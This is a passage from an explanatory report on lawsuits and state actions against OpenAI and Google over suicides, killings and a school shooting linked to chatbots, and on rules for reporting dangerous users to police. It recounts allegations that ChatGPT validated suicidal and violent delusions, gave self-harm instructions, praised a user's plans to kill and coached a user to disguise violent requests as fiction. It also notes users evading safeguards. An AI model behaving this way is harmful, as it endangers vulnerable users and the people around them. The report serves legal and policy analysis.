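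A dismissal at this stage might not be permanent. Judges often let plaintiffs amend a claim that lacks detail, and the plaintiffs could look for messages to or from Altman while their case against OpenAI continued. If they found evidence that he had approved the decision in June 2025, they could ask to add him back. California's normal deadline for injury and wrongful death claims would give the adult plaintiffs until February 2028.

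## How do these suits compare with other cases over harm linked to ChatGPT?

Before the September suits, Bond counted more than 30 lawsuits against OpenAI and other AI companies over suicides, mass shootings and other harm involving chatbot users. Most concerned ChatGPT. The 30 suits filed in September roughly doubled the total in a day.

The cases raise different legal problems depending on who suffered the harm and what OpenAI knew about the user.

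| Who suffered the harm | Main cases | What OpenAI allegedly knew beforehand | Main difficulty for the plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | *Raine* (a teenager's suicide); most of the coordinated California cases | In *Raine*, an automated system had flagged messages about self-harm | OpenAI can blame the user's own choices |
| Someone else, when OpenAI had not flagged the user | *Adams* (a man who killed his mother); the Florida State University suits | Nothing specific about the user, as far as is public | Showing that OpenAI could have foreseen the crime |
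| Someone else, when OpenAI had flagged the user | *Doe* (a stalking case); Tumbler Ridge | Staff had reviewed the user's account | Showing that OpenAI had a duty to act on what it knew |

Jay Edelson's firm brought *Raine*, *Adams*, *Doe* and the Tumbler Ridge suits. In eight months it went from suing over a user's death to suing over the deaths of people who had nothing to do with ChatGPT. It also sued Google in March 2026 over a Florida man's suicide. According to Edelson PC (2026), Google's chatbot Gemini had first led him to attempt a mass-casualty attack near Miami's airport.

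### Suicides and delusions among users

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August in state court in San Francisco. They allege that over months of conversations ChatGPT made him dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him specific instructions.

Matthew and Maria Raine's *Complaint* (2025) has seven counts, including defective design, failure to warn, wrongful death and unfair competition. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs make the same kinds of claim and add aiding and abetting.

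The Raines say OpenAI's automated system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm and that nobody stepped in. They do not describe anything like the staff debate over the Tumbler Ridge shooter. They also say that OpenAI had technology that could cut off such conversations. The company used it on requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). This is a useful argument about design because it suggests that a safer version was already possible, although software can recognise a copied song lyric more easily than a teenager in danger.

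In November 2025 OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken OpenAI's rules by getting around its safeguards. It has since made a similar defence over Tumbler Ridge, citing larger numbers. But the argument about rules works only against users and their families, because users accept OpenAI's terms and California juries can reduce damages for a death if the person who died was partly at fault. The children at Tumbler Ridge had not accepted any terms and were not at fault.

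Two other groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven more suits in California in November 2025. Four are over suicides. The plaintiffs in the other three survived and say ChatGPT damaged their mental health. The lawyers object to features such as ChatGPT's memory, its imitation of human empathy and its tendency to agree with users. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law Project, which had helped bring *Raine*, filed another four cases in October 2026.

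The two groups asked California's courts to put their cases and *Raine* before a single judge. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines and the plaintiff in *Adams*, who are all clients of Edelson's firm, opposed it. On 3 February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court granted the request for twelve cases, including *Raine* and *Adams*.

Coordination saves OpenAI from producing the same documents and witnesses twelve times, and it reduces the risk of contradictory rulings. But it can slow a plaintiff who was ahead of the others. The February order paused the cases, including any challenge to the complaints, until a permanent judge took over. In August, that judge, Ethan Schulman, was still deciding which lawyers would lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

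The Tumbler Ridge suits are outside this group because they are in federal court, and the coordination covers only California state cases. Edelson's firm had filed *Raine* and *Adams* in state court, so it may have chosen federal court for Tumbler Ridge partly to avoid the coordinated proceeding.

### Killings by users OpenAI had not flagged

On 5 August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's business partner Microsoft that December. The estate alleges that ChatGPT "validated a user's paranoid delusions about his own mother" (Fortune, 2025). There is no public sign that OpenAI had noticed Soelberg before the killing.

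Soelberg's estate brought a separate case in federal court, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, through another law firm. *Lyons* concerns the same conversations as *Adams*, but is about the user rather than the victim. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause *Lyons* because *Adams* was already under way.

In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to stop a family's suit claiming that ChatGPT provoked a murder-suicide. He wrote that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death was "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused Soelberg's suicide, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. So a jury could find OpenAI liable for one death and not the other, even though both followed the same chats.

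The Florida State University cases are closer to Tumbler Ridge because they also concern a school shooting. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two men, Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales, on the Tallahassee campus. Phoenix Ikner, a student, is accused of the shooting. Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI and Ikner in a Florida federal court in May 2026, and by October there were three suits.

Joshi's complaint alleges that the conversations fed Ikner's delusions and encouraged him to carry out his plan. More of the evidence is public than in the Tumbler Ridge suits. According to Orlando Weekly, the news site Florida Phoenix reviewed 13,000 messages between Ikner and ChatGPT, the last sent minutes before the shooting. OpenAI told the Associated Press that ChatGPT gave factual answers available across the internet and did not encourage anything illegal (Fortune, 2026).

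That defence would be harder to use for some of the replies quoted in the Tumbler Ridge complaints. ChatGPT allegedly told a user that she would be "worshipped" for killing people, which is not public information in the way that the usual timing of school shootings is.

One of Joshi's lawyers argued that if Ikner had been talking to a person, that person would have told someone else, who would have checked on him (FOX 13's *Lawsuit against OpenAI claims that ChatGPT helped suspect plan FSU mass shooting*). Tumbler Ridge is a reason to doubt this, because people at OpenAI read and discussed the shooter's messages and the company still did not call the police. Human review would have helped at Florida State only if the reviewers had also had a rule requiring them to act.

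### Users OpenAI had already flagged

In April 2026, less than three weeks before the first Tumbler Ridge suits, Edelson's firm sued OpenAI on behalf of a woman it calls Jane Doe. She says ChatGPT encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and clients.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Doe alleges OpenAI deactivated the man's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons". A human safety team reviewed the account the next day and restored it, she says, although it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and named people he was targeting. Doe also reported him herself, and OpenAI allegedly called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action. Police later arrested him, and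 he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. After Doe sued, OpenAI said it had suspended the relevant accounts. There seems to be no public ruling on her claims yet.

Tumbler Ridge is still the clearest case involving a flagged user, because OpenAI admits it flagged and reviewed the shooter's account, while Doe has yet to prove what the company knew about her stalker. OpenAI can also say that a reviewer restored the stalker's account after misjudging whether he was dangerous, but it can't claim the same mistake about the shooter, because it closed her account and has since said it would report the same account today.

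Doe's case is stronger than the Tumbler Ridge suits on whether the victim was identifiable, which California's duty to warn, established in *Tarasoff*, depends heavily on. The stalker's chats named his targets, and Doe had told OpenAI that she was in danger. Nothing public shows that the Tumbler Ridge shooter named her school on the first account. A judge might therefore accept that OpenAI had a duty to Doe, who had asked it for help, even if the judge were reluctant to create a duty to a whole town.

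OpenAI's prior knowledge of a user changes these parts of a case:

- **The claim itself.** In *Raine* and *Adams*, the plaintiffs have to persuade a court that ChatGPT's design or its replies were at fault. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can also sue over a decision that employees made. That claim largely avoids the arguments about free speech and about whether ChatGPT is a product.
- **Foreseeability.** OpenAI says it could not have known what the Florida State gunman was planning. It cannot say so as easily about a user whose messages its staff had discussed.
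- **Punitive damages.** Ignoring a specific warning is better evidence of conscious disregard for safety than selling a product with a general weakness.

The flag doesn't remove the main obstacle to the claim over the June 2025 decision. The police officers in *Tarasoff* also knew about the danger, and California's supreme court held that they owed the victim no duty. The flag also covers only the first account, so on OpenAI's version of events, the shooter was an unflagged user again once she opened the second.

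### Florida and eight other states

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI and Altman. The suit has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026). The state says OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe and reliable, especially for children, while knowing it was dangerous.

The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) blames OpenAI for mass shootings, suicides, addiction among children and a loss of critical thinking. It also alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production. But it makes every allegation on information and belief, except those about the defendants' public statements.

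Florida has an easier task than the Tumbler Ridge families. To win on deceptive practices, it has to show that OpenAI's claims were likely to mislead consumers, not that ChatGPT caused a particular death. It can seek penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, and it says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum would be $10 billion. A court would probably impose far less, and the money would go to the state, not to victims.

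On 28 September Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing AI models without outside guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Unlike the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, Florida does not have to show that ChatGPT is likely to harm it again, because it is suing in its own courts under a law that lets it seek such orders. A Florida county judge may still hesitate to tell a San Francisco company what it can develop, but the request about minors is more realistic.

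Florida is also conducting a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the university shooting. Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They share lawyers, and their complaints have large passages of text in common, but each state filed in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix point out that nine state courts will now consider many of the same claims in parallel.

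### What have the courts decided?

No court seems to have ruled on whether a claim over suicide or violence linked to ChatGPT is legally valid. The main rulings in the other cases are about which court should hear them:

- On 3 February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated the twelve state cases, as OpenAI wanted.
- On 13 April Seeborg let *Lyons* continue alongside *Adams*. The plaintiffs' firm, Hagens Berman, lists this as a denied motion to dismiss, which is accurate but makes it sound more important than it was. OpenAI had not yet asked him to decide whether the claims were valid. The case has since moved to Judge William Orrick.
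- In September a federal judge sent Florida's suit back to state court. OpenAI had moved it to federal court because Florida cited a federal law on children's privacy. The judge held that the state-law claims did not give the federal court jurisdiction, as Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported.

OpenAI has therefore won one of these three arguments and lost two. Its request to send the Tumbler Ridge suits to Canada is a similar dispute, and each of these disputes takes months. Companies facing many lawsuits often begin with them, so the request isn't a sign that OpenAI thinks the claims are strong.

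The most useful ruling for the plaintiffs is still *Garcia*, which let product claims against Character.AI proceed before the companies settled. OpenAI has no publicly known settlement in the cases described here, and the only known mediation over Tumbler Ridge failed. No trial dates appear to be public.

OpenAI has won a case over a different kind of harm. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for the company in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had warned users that it could make mistakes and the journalist had not believed the claim. Such a warning can help OpenAI in court when the danger is that a reader will be misled, but it would not have kept anyone in Tumbler Ridge safe.

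### How much would a ruling in one case affect the others?

Trial judges do not bind each other. If Orrick rules in *Lyons* that ChatGPT is a product, Corley can disagree. She would probably take his reasons seriously, though, because both sit in the same federal district and would be applying California law. Only the Ninth Circuit or the US Supreme Court could bind both on a question of federal law such as the First Amendment.

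California's state courts have final authority over California law. Schulman's rulings would not bind Corley, but they can be appealed to a state appeals court, whose decisions federal judges normally follow unless they have good reason to think the state's supreme court would disagree. An appeal in *Raine* could therefore settle the product question for the Tumbler Ridge suits. An appeal in *Doe* could matter even more, because it might decide whether an AI company has a duty to warn about a user it has flagged.

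The Florida State cases will probably have the least influence on the duty to warn. The federal judge there would normally apply Florida law, and in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991) a Florida appeals court refused to adopt *Tarasoff* even for psychiatrists. If OpenAI wins there on that point, Corley could reasonably say that California law is different. A Florida ruling on free speech would be more relevant because the First Amendment applies in both states, but it still would not bind her.

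Florida law is better for the plaintiffs on damages. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a man shot in a Wal-Mart car park sued the store for poor security, and Florida's supreme court refused to let the store shift part of the blame to the gunman. In California, OpenAI could use the shooter's share of the fault to reduce what it owes for non-financial harm.

A final judgment can have a stronger effect on other cases than a ruling on the law. If a jury found in one case that a version of ChatGPT was defective, plaintiffs in other cases could ask their judges to stop OpenAI from disputing it again. The US Supreme Court allowed this in *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), though judges can refuse when it would be unfair. OpenAI could not use a win the same way against people who were not part of the first case, because they are entitled to argue the issue themselves. This gives the company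 a reason to settle its weakest case before a verdict. How much a finding of a defect helped the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs would depend on whether the shooter had used the same version of ChatGPT.

### What do the lawyers and their critics say?

The plaintiffs' lawyers say ordinary rules about dangerous products and careless companies should apply to chatbots. Edelson told Bond that lives in Tumbler Ridge were destroyed "based on decisions made by people at OpenAI". Bakari Sellers, who represents the Chabba family, argued that "there has to be something in place" to stop a chatbot from helping someone plan a massacre, according to Observer Local News' *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT assisted in FSU shooting*.

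Public statements by Edelson's firm need some caution, because it works for a share of any winnings and describes its cases on a page that invites new clients. The page says the complaints allege that OpenAI "knew about the shooting eight months in advance". The more careful allegation is that staff thought the shooter was a credible threat, not that they knew she would attack this school. The page also places all eight killings at the school, although two of the victims died at home.

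Critics object that the lawsuits blame a tool for what a disturbed person did with it, and they also worry about free speech. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a civil liberties group, argued in *Garcia* that the First Amendment protects what chatbots write. If companies have to pay whenever a conversation precedes a tragedy, they may refuse to discuss suicide or violence at all, even with people who would benefit. This objection is persuasive against a broad rule about what ChatGPT can write, but much less so against the claim that OpenAI should have called the police.

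The growing number of lawsuits is also weak evidence that ChatGPT makes people more dangerous. The lawyers who asked for coordination put ChatGPT's weekly US users at 67.7 million in August 2025. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT had no effect and its users were typical, about 9,500 of them would die by suicide every year, and many would leave behind worrying conversations with it. The plaintiffs can answer that each case depends on what ChatGPT wrote to one person, and that an average cannot show whether it made that person worse.

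Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, objects instead that lawmakers have left companies to police themselves. The lawsuits are a slow substitute for regulation. The Raines sued in August 2025, and more than a year later the court still does not seem to have ruled on whether their claims are valid.

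## When should an AI company report a user to the police?

Canadian law does not yet require AI companies to report users who seem likely to attack someone, so each company sets its own rule. OpenAI has loosened its rule since it reviewed the shooter's first account. A bill before Parliament would require companies to disclose their rules, but not to report anyone. British Columbia wants a national standard for reporting.

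### What OpenAI has changed

In its April 2026 policy, OpenAI promises to notify police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This sounds much like the old rule, but reviewers no longer need the user to have mentioned a target, a method or a date to conclude that such a risk exists.

OpenAI describes the process in these steps:

1. Automated systems scan conversations and flag possible threats.
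2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged messages, the conversation around them and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on.
3. Investigators assess the most serious cases using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
4. If OpenAI concludes that the risk is imminent and credible, it notifies the police.

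OpenAI does not identify who finally decides whether to report a user to the police, and the company and the plaintiffs dispute who made that decision in June 2025.

O'Leary's assurance that OpenAI would now report the June 2025 account is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. OpenAI has not published the detailed criteria, and most of the chats from the first account are still secret. Anyone at the company who reviews the account again knows what its owner later did, and a disaster nearly always looks more predictable afterwards. A better test would mix those chats with similar ones from harmless users and give them to reviewers who did not know the case.

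OpenAI made further promises in March, when Altman met Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, by video. According to Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols* (2026), Solomon said that Canadian privacy, mental health and law enforcement experts would help review high-risk cases involving Canadian users, and that OpenAI would give the government a report on the new procedures.

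The April policy supports some of these commitments more than others.

| Commitment | What OpenAI published in April |
|---|---|
| Looser criteria for reporting users | Confirmed, but without the detailed criteria |
| Direct contacts with Canadian police | Nothing |
| Better detection of banned users who return | OpenAI aims to ban a user's other accounts and block new ones, but gives no success rate |
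| Helplines close to the user | ChatGPT shows local crisis resources |
| Canadian experts in case reviews | Mental health and behavioural experts take part, but OpenAI does not say whether any are Canadian |

The police contacts would help, since two days after the shooting OpenAI was asking a provincial official how to reach the RCMP. But they would not have changed the company's decision in June 2025 not to call the police. Detecting returning users matters more, because if OpenAI can't connect a new account to a banned one, its reviewers will judge the new account without the history that makes it alarming.

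Solomon also asked Altman to apply the new rules to old cases and give police information where necessary. Engadget did not know whether OpenAI had agreed. This may be Solomon's most useful request, because OpenAI probably has records of other people it banned for violent content but did not report under the earlier, stricter rule. Some of those cases might meet the current rule.

### Anthropic and Google

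Other large AI companies have reserved the right to contact the police. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, said in its 2025 privacy policy that it could disclose personal data when it considered this necessary to protect someone's health or safety. Google's general policy on government requests has long allowed it to give an agency information that could prevent a death or serious injury, and its examples include bomb threats and school shootings.

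Both companies allow themselves to disclose information but don't promise to. Neither document explains what in a chat would lead to a report. Google's policy also deals mainly with emergencies in which the authorities ask for information, but in June 2025 nobody outside OpenAI knew there was anything to ask for.

### Canada's Bill C-34

As soon as the first account became public, Canadian ministers threatened to legislate. Justice Minister Sean Fraser said the government would make changes if OpenAI did not make them very quickly, according to a February report in The Logic, a Canadian business news site.

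An earlier online harms bill, which died in 2025, covered social media but not chatbots. Two weeks after the attack, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026) urged the government to include chatbots. The government did so in Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which it introduced on 10 June 2026.

Michael Geist (2026), in *Everything All At Once*, wrote that the government had resisted pressure to make reporting to the police mandatory. Geist is a Canadian law professor who had argued against such a duty. Under the bill, a chatbot company would instead have to give a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, a "digital safety plan" and publish most of it. Section 58 of the bill, on the website of the Parliament of Canada, requires the plan to include:

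- the criteria and process, "if any", that the company uses to decide whether to tell police that someone may kill or seriously injure another person;
- how many times it told them;
- which police forces it told, and in what circumstances.

The words "if any" mean that a company with no procedure for calling the police could comply by disclosing that it had none. The public version of the plan would also leave out the circumstances of each report and anything that could harm an investigation. Still, the regulator would learn much that OpenAI has not made public in its single quarterly total, including how many reports went to Canadian police forces.

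Section 51 of the bill also requires a chatbot to break off the conversation immediately if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a person. The same applies to suicide and self-harm. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes this as almost certainly a direct response to Tumbler Ridge.

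It might not have stopped the shooter's conversations. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT taught her to present violent requests as fiction, and someone who asks for a story has not clearly expressed an intention to act. If companies interpreted the section broadly enough to cover her, they would also interrupt many novelists. A crisis line is also more likely to help someone who is frightened by their thoughts than someone who has made up their mind. If the user ignores the crisis line, the company does not have to tell anyone else.

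Section 53 may be more relevant to the ChatGPT replies at issue in the lawsuits. It would require companies to reduce the risk that their chatbots encourage acts that could cause death or serious injury. A company's employees could report failures to the Commission and ask it to keep their names secret. This could help staff alarmed by such replies, but probably not those who wanted to call the police and were overruled, because the bill creates no duty to call.

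The Commission could fine a company up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and courts could impose larger fines for the most serious offences.

None of this was law by early December 2026. The House of Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November (Geist, 2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). On 5 December one day of public testimony remained, and the committee was due to consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*). The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. MediaPolicy.ca expected the main arguments to be about the age limit and the definition of hate speech, which suggests that reporting to the police is not a priority.

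DLA Piper warns that the bill could take years to come fully into force after Parliament passes it, because so many details depend on later regulations, including how many users a service needs before the law covers it. A later review would have to consider whether to make reporting mandatory. Geist describes this as a five-year review, while DLA Piper reports that the first full review is due within three years of the law taking effect.

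### British Columbia and the United States

When Ottawa introduced the bill, British Columbia's Attorney General, Niki Sharma, called it a promising step but said it fell short of the province's request for "a clear national reporting threshold" (Government of British Columbia, 2026). She wanted platforms to report "credible threats of violence or plans for harm".

Sharma's standard does not include the word "imminent". If the plaintiffs are right that OpenAI's investigators thought the shooter posed a credible threat, the standard would have required a report in June 2025, even with no sign of when she might act. The April plaintiffs are asking Corley to order something similar, but her order would bind only OpenAI.

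California and New York already had laws on companion chatbots before the attack, and Geist sees the Canadian bill's chatbot duties as similar to theirs. But those laws focus on users who may harm themselves, while the bill would also cover threats to other people.

US federal law requires online services to report one kind of content, child sexual abuse material. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a clearing house that passes them to the police. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), in a University of Minnesota law journal, argues for a wider duty that would cover serious threats of violence. It is an academic proposal, not a bill. One advantage is that experts, rather than the companies, would screen the content.

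The article cites the EU's Digital Services Act as a precedent. The act requires services that store users' content to promptly inform the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, including one that is likely to happen. Legislators wrote that rule mainly with websites and social media in mind, and it is less clear how it applies to a private conversation with a chatbot.

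### How many innocent people would a company report?

Whatever the law requires, someone has to decide how worrying a conversation must be. An example with invented numbers shows why that is difficult.

Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 20 of them are planning a deadly attack. An automated system flags 100,000 users, including all 20 attackers. A human reviewer then looks at each flagged user and is right 95% of the time, whether or not the user is dangerous.

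The reviewer, who is right 95% of the time, reports 19 of the 20 attackers but also 5% of the 99,980 harmless users, which is 4,999 people. That is about 263 harmless users reported for each attacker.

The company could use a stricter threshold. Suppose that if it reports only users who show strong signs of serious intent, it finds 12 attackers and wrongly reports 0.5% of the harmless users. If it also requires a target and a date, it finds only four attackers but wrongly reports just 0.02%.

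| Threshold (all figures assumed) | Attackers reported | Attackers missed | Innocent people reported | Innocent people per attacker found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any credible sign of danger | 19 | 1 | 4,999 | About 263 |
| Strong signs of serious intent | 12 | 8 | 500 | About 42 |
| Serious intent, a target and a date | 4 | 16 | 20 | 5 |

The strictest rule makes the company's reports most accurate, but it misses 16 of the 20 attackers. With the middle rule, the company finds eight more attackers but also reports 480 more innocent people, or 60 for each extra attacker. With the loosest rule, it finds another seven attackers but reports about 643 more innocent people for each one. So loosening a very strict rule can be well worth it even if loosening it further is not.

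OpenAI's change after June 2025 resembles the first of those moves, since it no longer expects users to reveal their target and timing. Whether the new threshold is right depends on the company's actual error rates, which it has not published.

The example is too simple in some ways. Some attackers never mention their plans to a chatbot, and automated systems miss some who do. Reporting an attacker does not guarantee that the police will stop the attack. Some of the "innocent" people will be suicidal, or violent at home, so a police visit might help them or their families even though they were never going to attack a school.

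Better information would improve the figures but wouldn't change the threshold. In Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI had the shooter's chats, while the RCMP knew about the earlier calls to her home and the guns it had seized there. Each had evidence the other needed, which is a good reason for a company to involve the police, or specialists with access to police records, before it is certain that a user is dangerous.

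### The case for mandatory reporting

Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator who objects to AI companies policing themselves, wants laws that require them to report threats, Brumfiel reported.

Marple's argument does not depend on the disputed claim that public relations staff blocked a call to the police in June 2025. A company always has some reason to avoid telling the police that a teenager has been discussing murder with its product. A legal duty to report would greatly strengthen the case of an employee who wanted to call them.

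It would also stop companies from competing to be lenient. The shooter used Grok as well as ChatGPT, and if only one company reported its users, dangerous people could move to another. (A national law could not reach someone who runs a freely available model on their own computer, where no company sees the conversation.)

There is good evidence that tips prevent attacks. In 2021 the US Secret Service published a study of 67 averted school attack plots. Many were discovered because the plotter had told someone, often a classmate, who then reported it. A plotter may now tell a chatbot first, and a chatbot will not report the plan to a teacher as a classmate might.

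CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, points out that age restrictions on chatbots do not settle what companies must do when they detect alarming behaviour from a user of any age. The shooter was 18 by the time of the attack, so an age limit would no longer have applied to her.

But a law needs a precise threshold, and few supporters have proposed one. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, wants the law to cover AI platforms. She told The Logic that if the government gets involved, it will have to define the threshold "very narrowly".

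### Surveillance and wrongful police visits

In August 2025, OpenAI disclosed that it might pass threats against other people to the police. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes the angry reaction from critics who thought the company was reporting too much. OpenAI said at the time that it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Six months later, other critics attacked the company for reporting too little.

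Geist made the privacy argument in a newspaper column, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026). He warned that a duty to report would encourage companies to watch their users more closely, and that the same reasoning could extend to e-mails, text messages and documents stored online. He wanted companies to publish their standards and yearly totals first, and the government to develop common rules if those standards proved too strict. In another article, Geist (2026) recalled that an earlier Canadian online harms proposal drew wide criticism for encouraging platforms to monitor users and report them quickly to the police.

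OpenAI already scans its users' chats, so a duty to report people whom its own reviewers consider dangerous would not require it to read anything more. The surveillance objection is therefore weaker against such a duty than against a law that made every company search for dangerous people.

Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian civil liberties group, thinks even Bill C-34 goes too far. In an Epoch Times opinion article, he argues that large fines and vague duties will push companies to monitor every chat and send harmless ones to the police as a precaution. He adds that police could then see private messages that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to see.

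Neilson is right about monitoring, because a chatbot can't interrupt users who express violent intentions unless something checks what they write. His prediction about the police is less convincing, because Section 51 would require the company to direct the user to a crisis service but not to send the conversation to anyone. The bill also sets no penalty for choosing not to call the police.

A mandatory reporting law could well have the effect he fears, though, if it punished companies for missing an attacker but not for reporting innocent people. The American clearing house for child abuse material received more than 36 million reports in 2023. Stanford researchers found in 2024 that police struggled to pick out the urgent ones, partly because many contained too little information. A law on violent threats could reduce this problem by protecting companies that made a careful, documented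 decision not to report.

Mistaken reports can seriously harm people. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen genitals for a doctor. Google's system flagged the pictures as abuse, human review did not catch the mistake, and the company reported him. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google still refused to restore his account, the New York Times reported in 2022.

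A police visit can also be dangerous for someone in distress. In June 2020, an officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot and killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman, during a wellness check. He said she had approached him with a knife, and prosecutors did not charge him. Visits rarely end this way, but a rule that sends officers to thousands of harmless people will produce some bad encounters. In non-urgent cases, sending a mental health worker or calling first would reduce the risk.

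People may also stop talking about violent thoughts if they expect to be reported. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Brumfiel he worries that overly strict regulation could make chatbots less useful to people who need them. There is some evidence of a similar effect in therapy. In a 2014 paper, the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn about dangerous patients had increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have hidden their thoughts, or therapists may have avoided treating them. This result is a reason not to assume that more reporting always saves lives, though it comes from only one study, and therapy differs from conversations with a chatbot that allegedly praised a user's plans.

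These objections apply much more strongly to the loosest threshold in the example than to the middle one. A reasonable duty would apply when trained reviewers conclude that a user seriously intends to hurt people, even if the user has given no date. The company could send the case to a specialist unit that can check police records before anyone visits the user. If the plaintiffs' account of June 2025 is accurate, that duty would have covered the shooter.

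Setting the threshold well would also require knowing how many of the people reported earlier turned out to be dangerous, how many were harmless, and how the police treated them. OpenAI has not published this. Bill C-34 would require companies to count their reports to the police but does not specifically require information about the outcomes, though the government could add that requirement by regulation.
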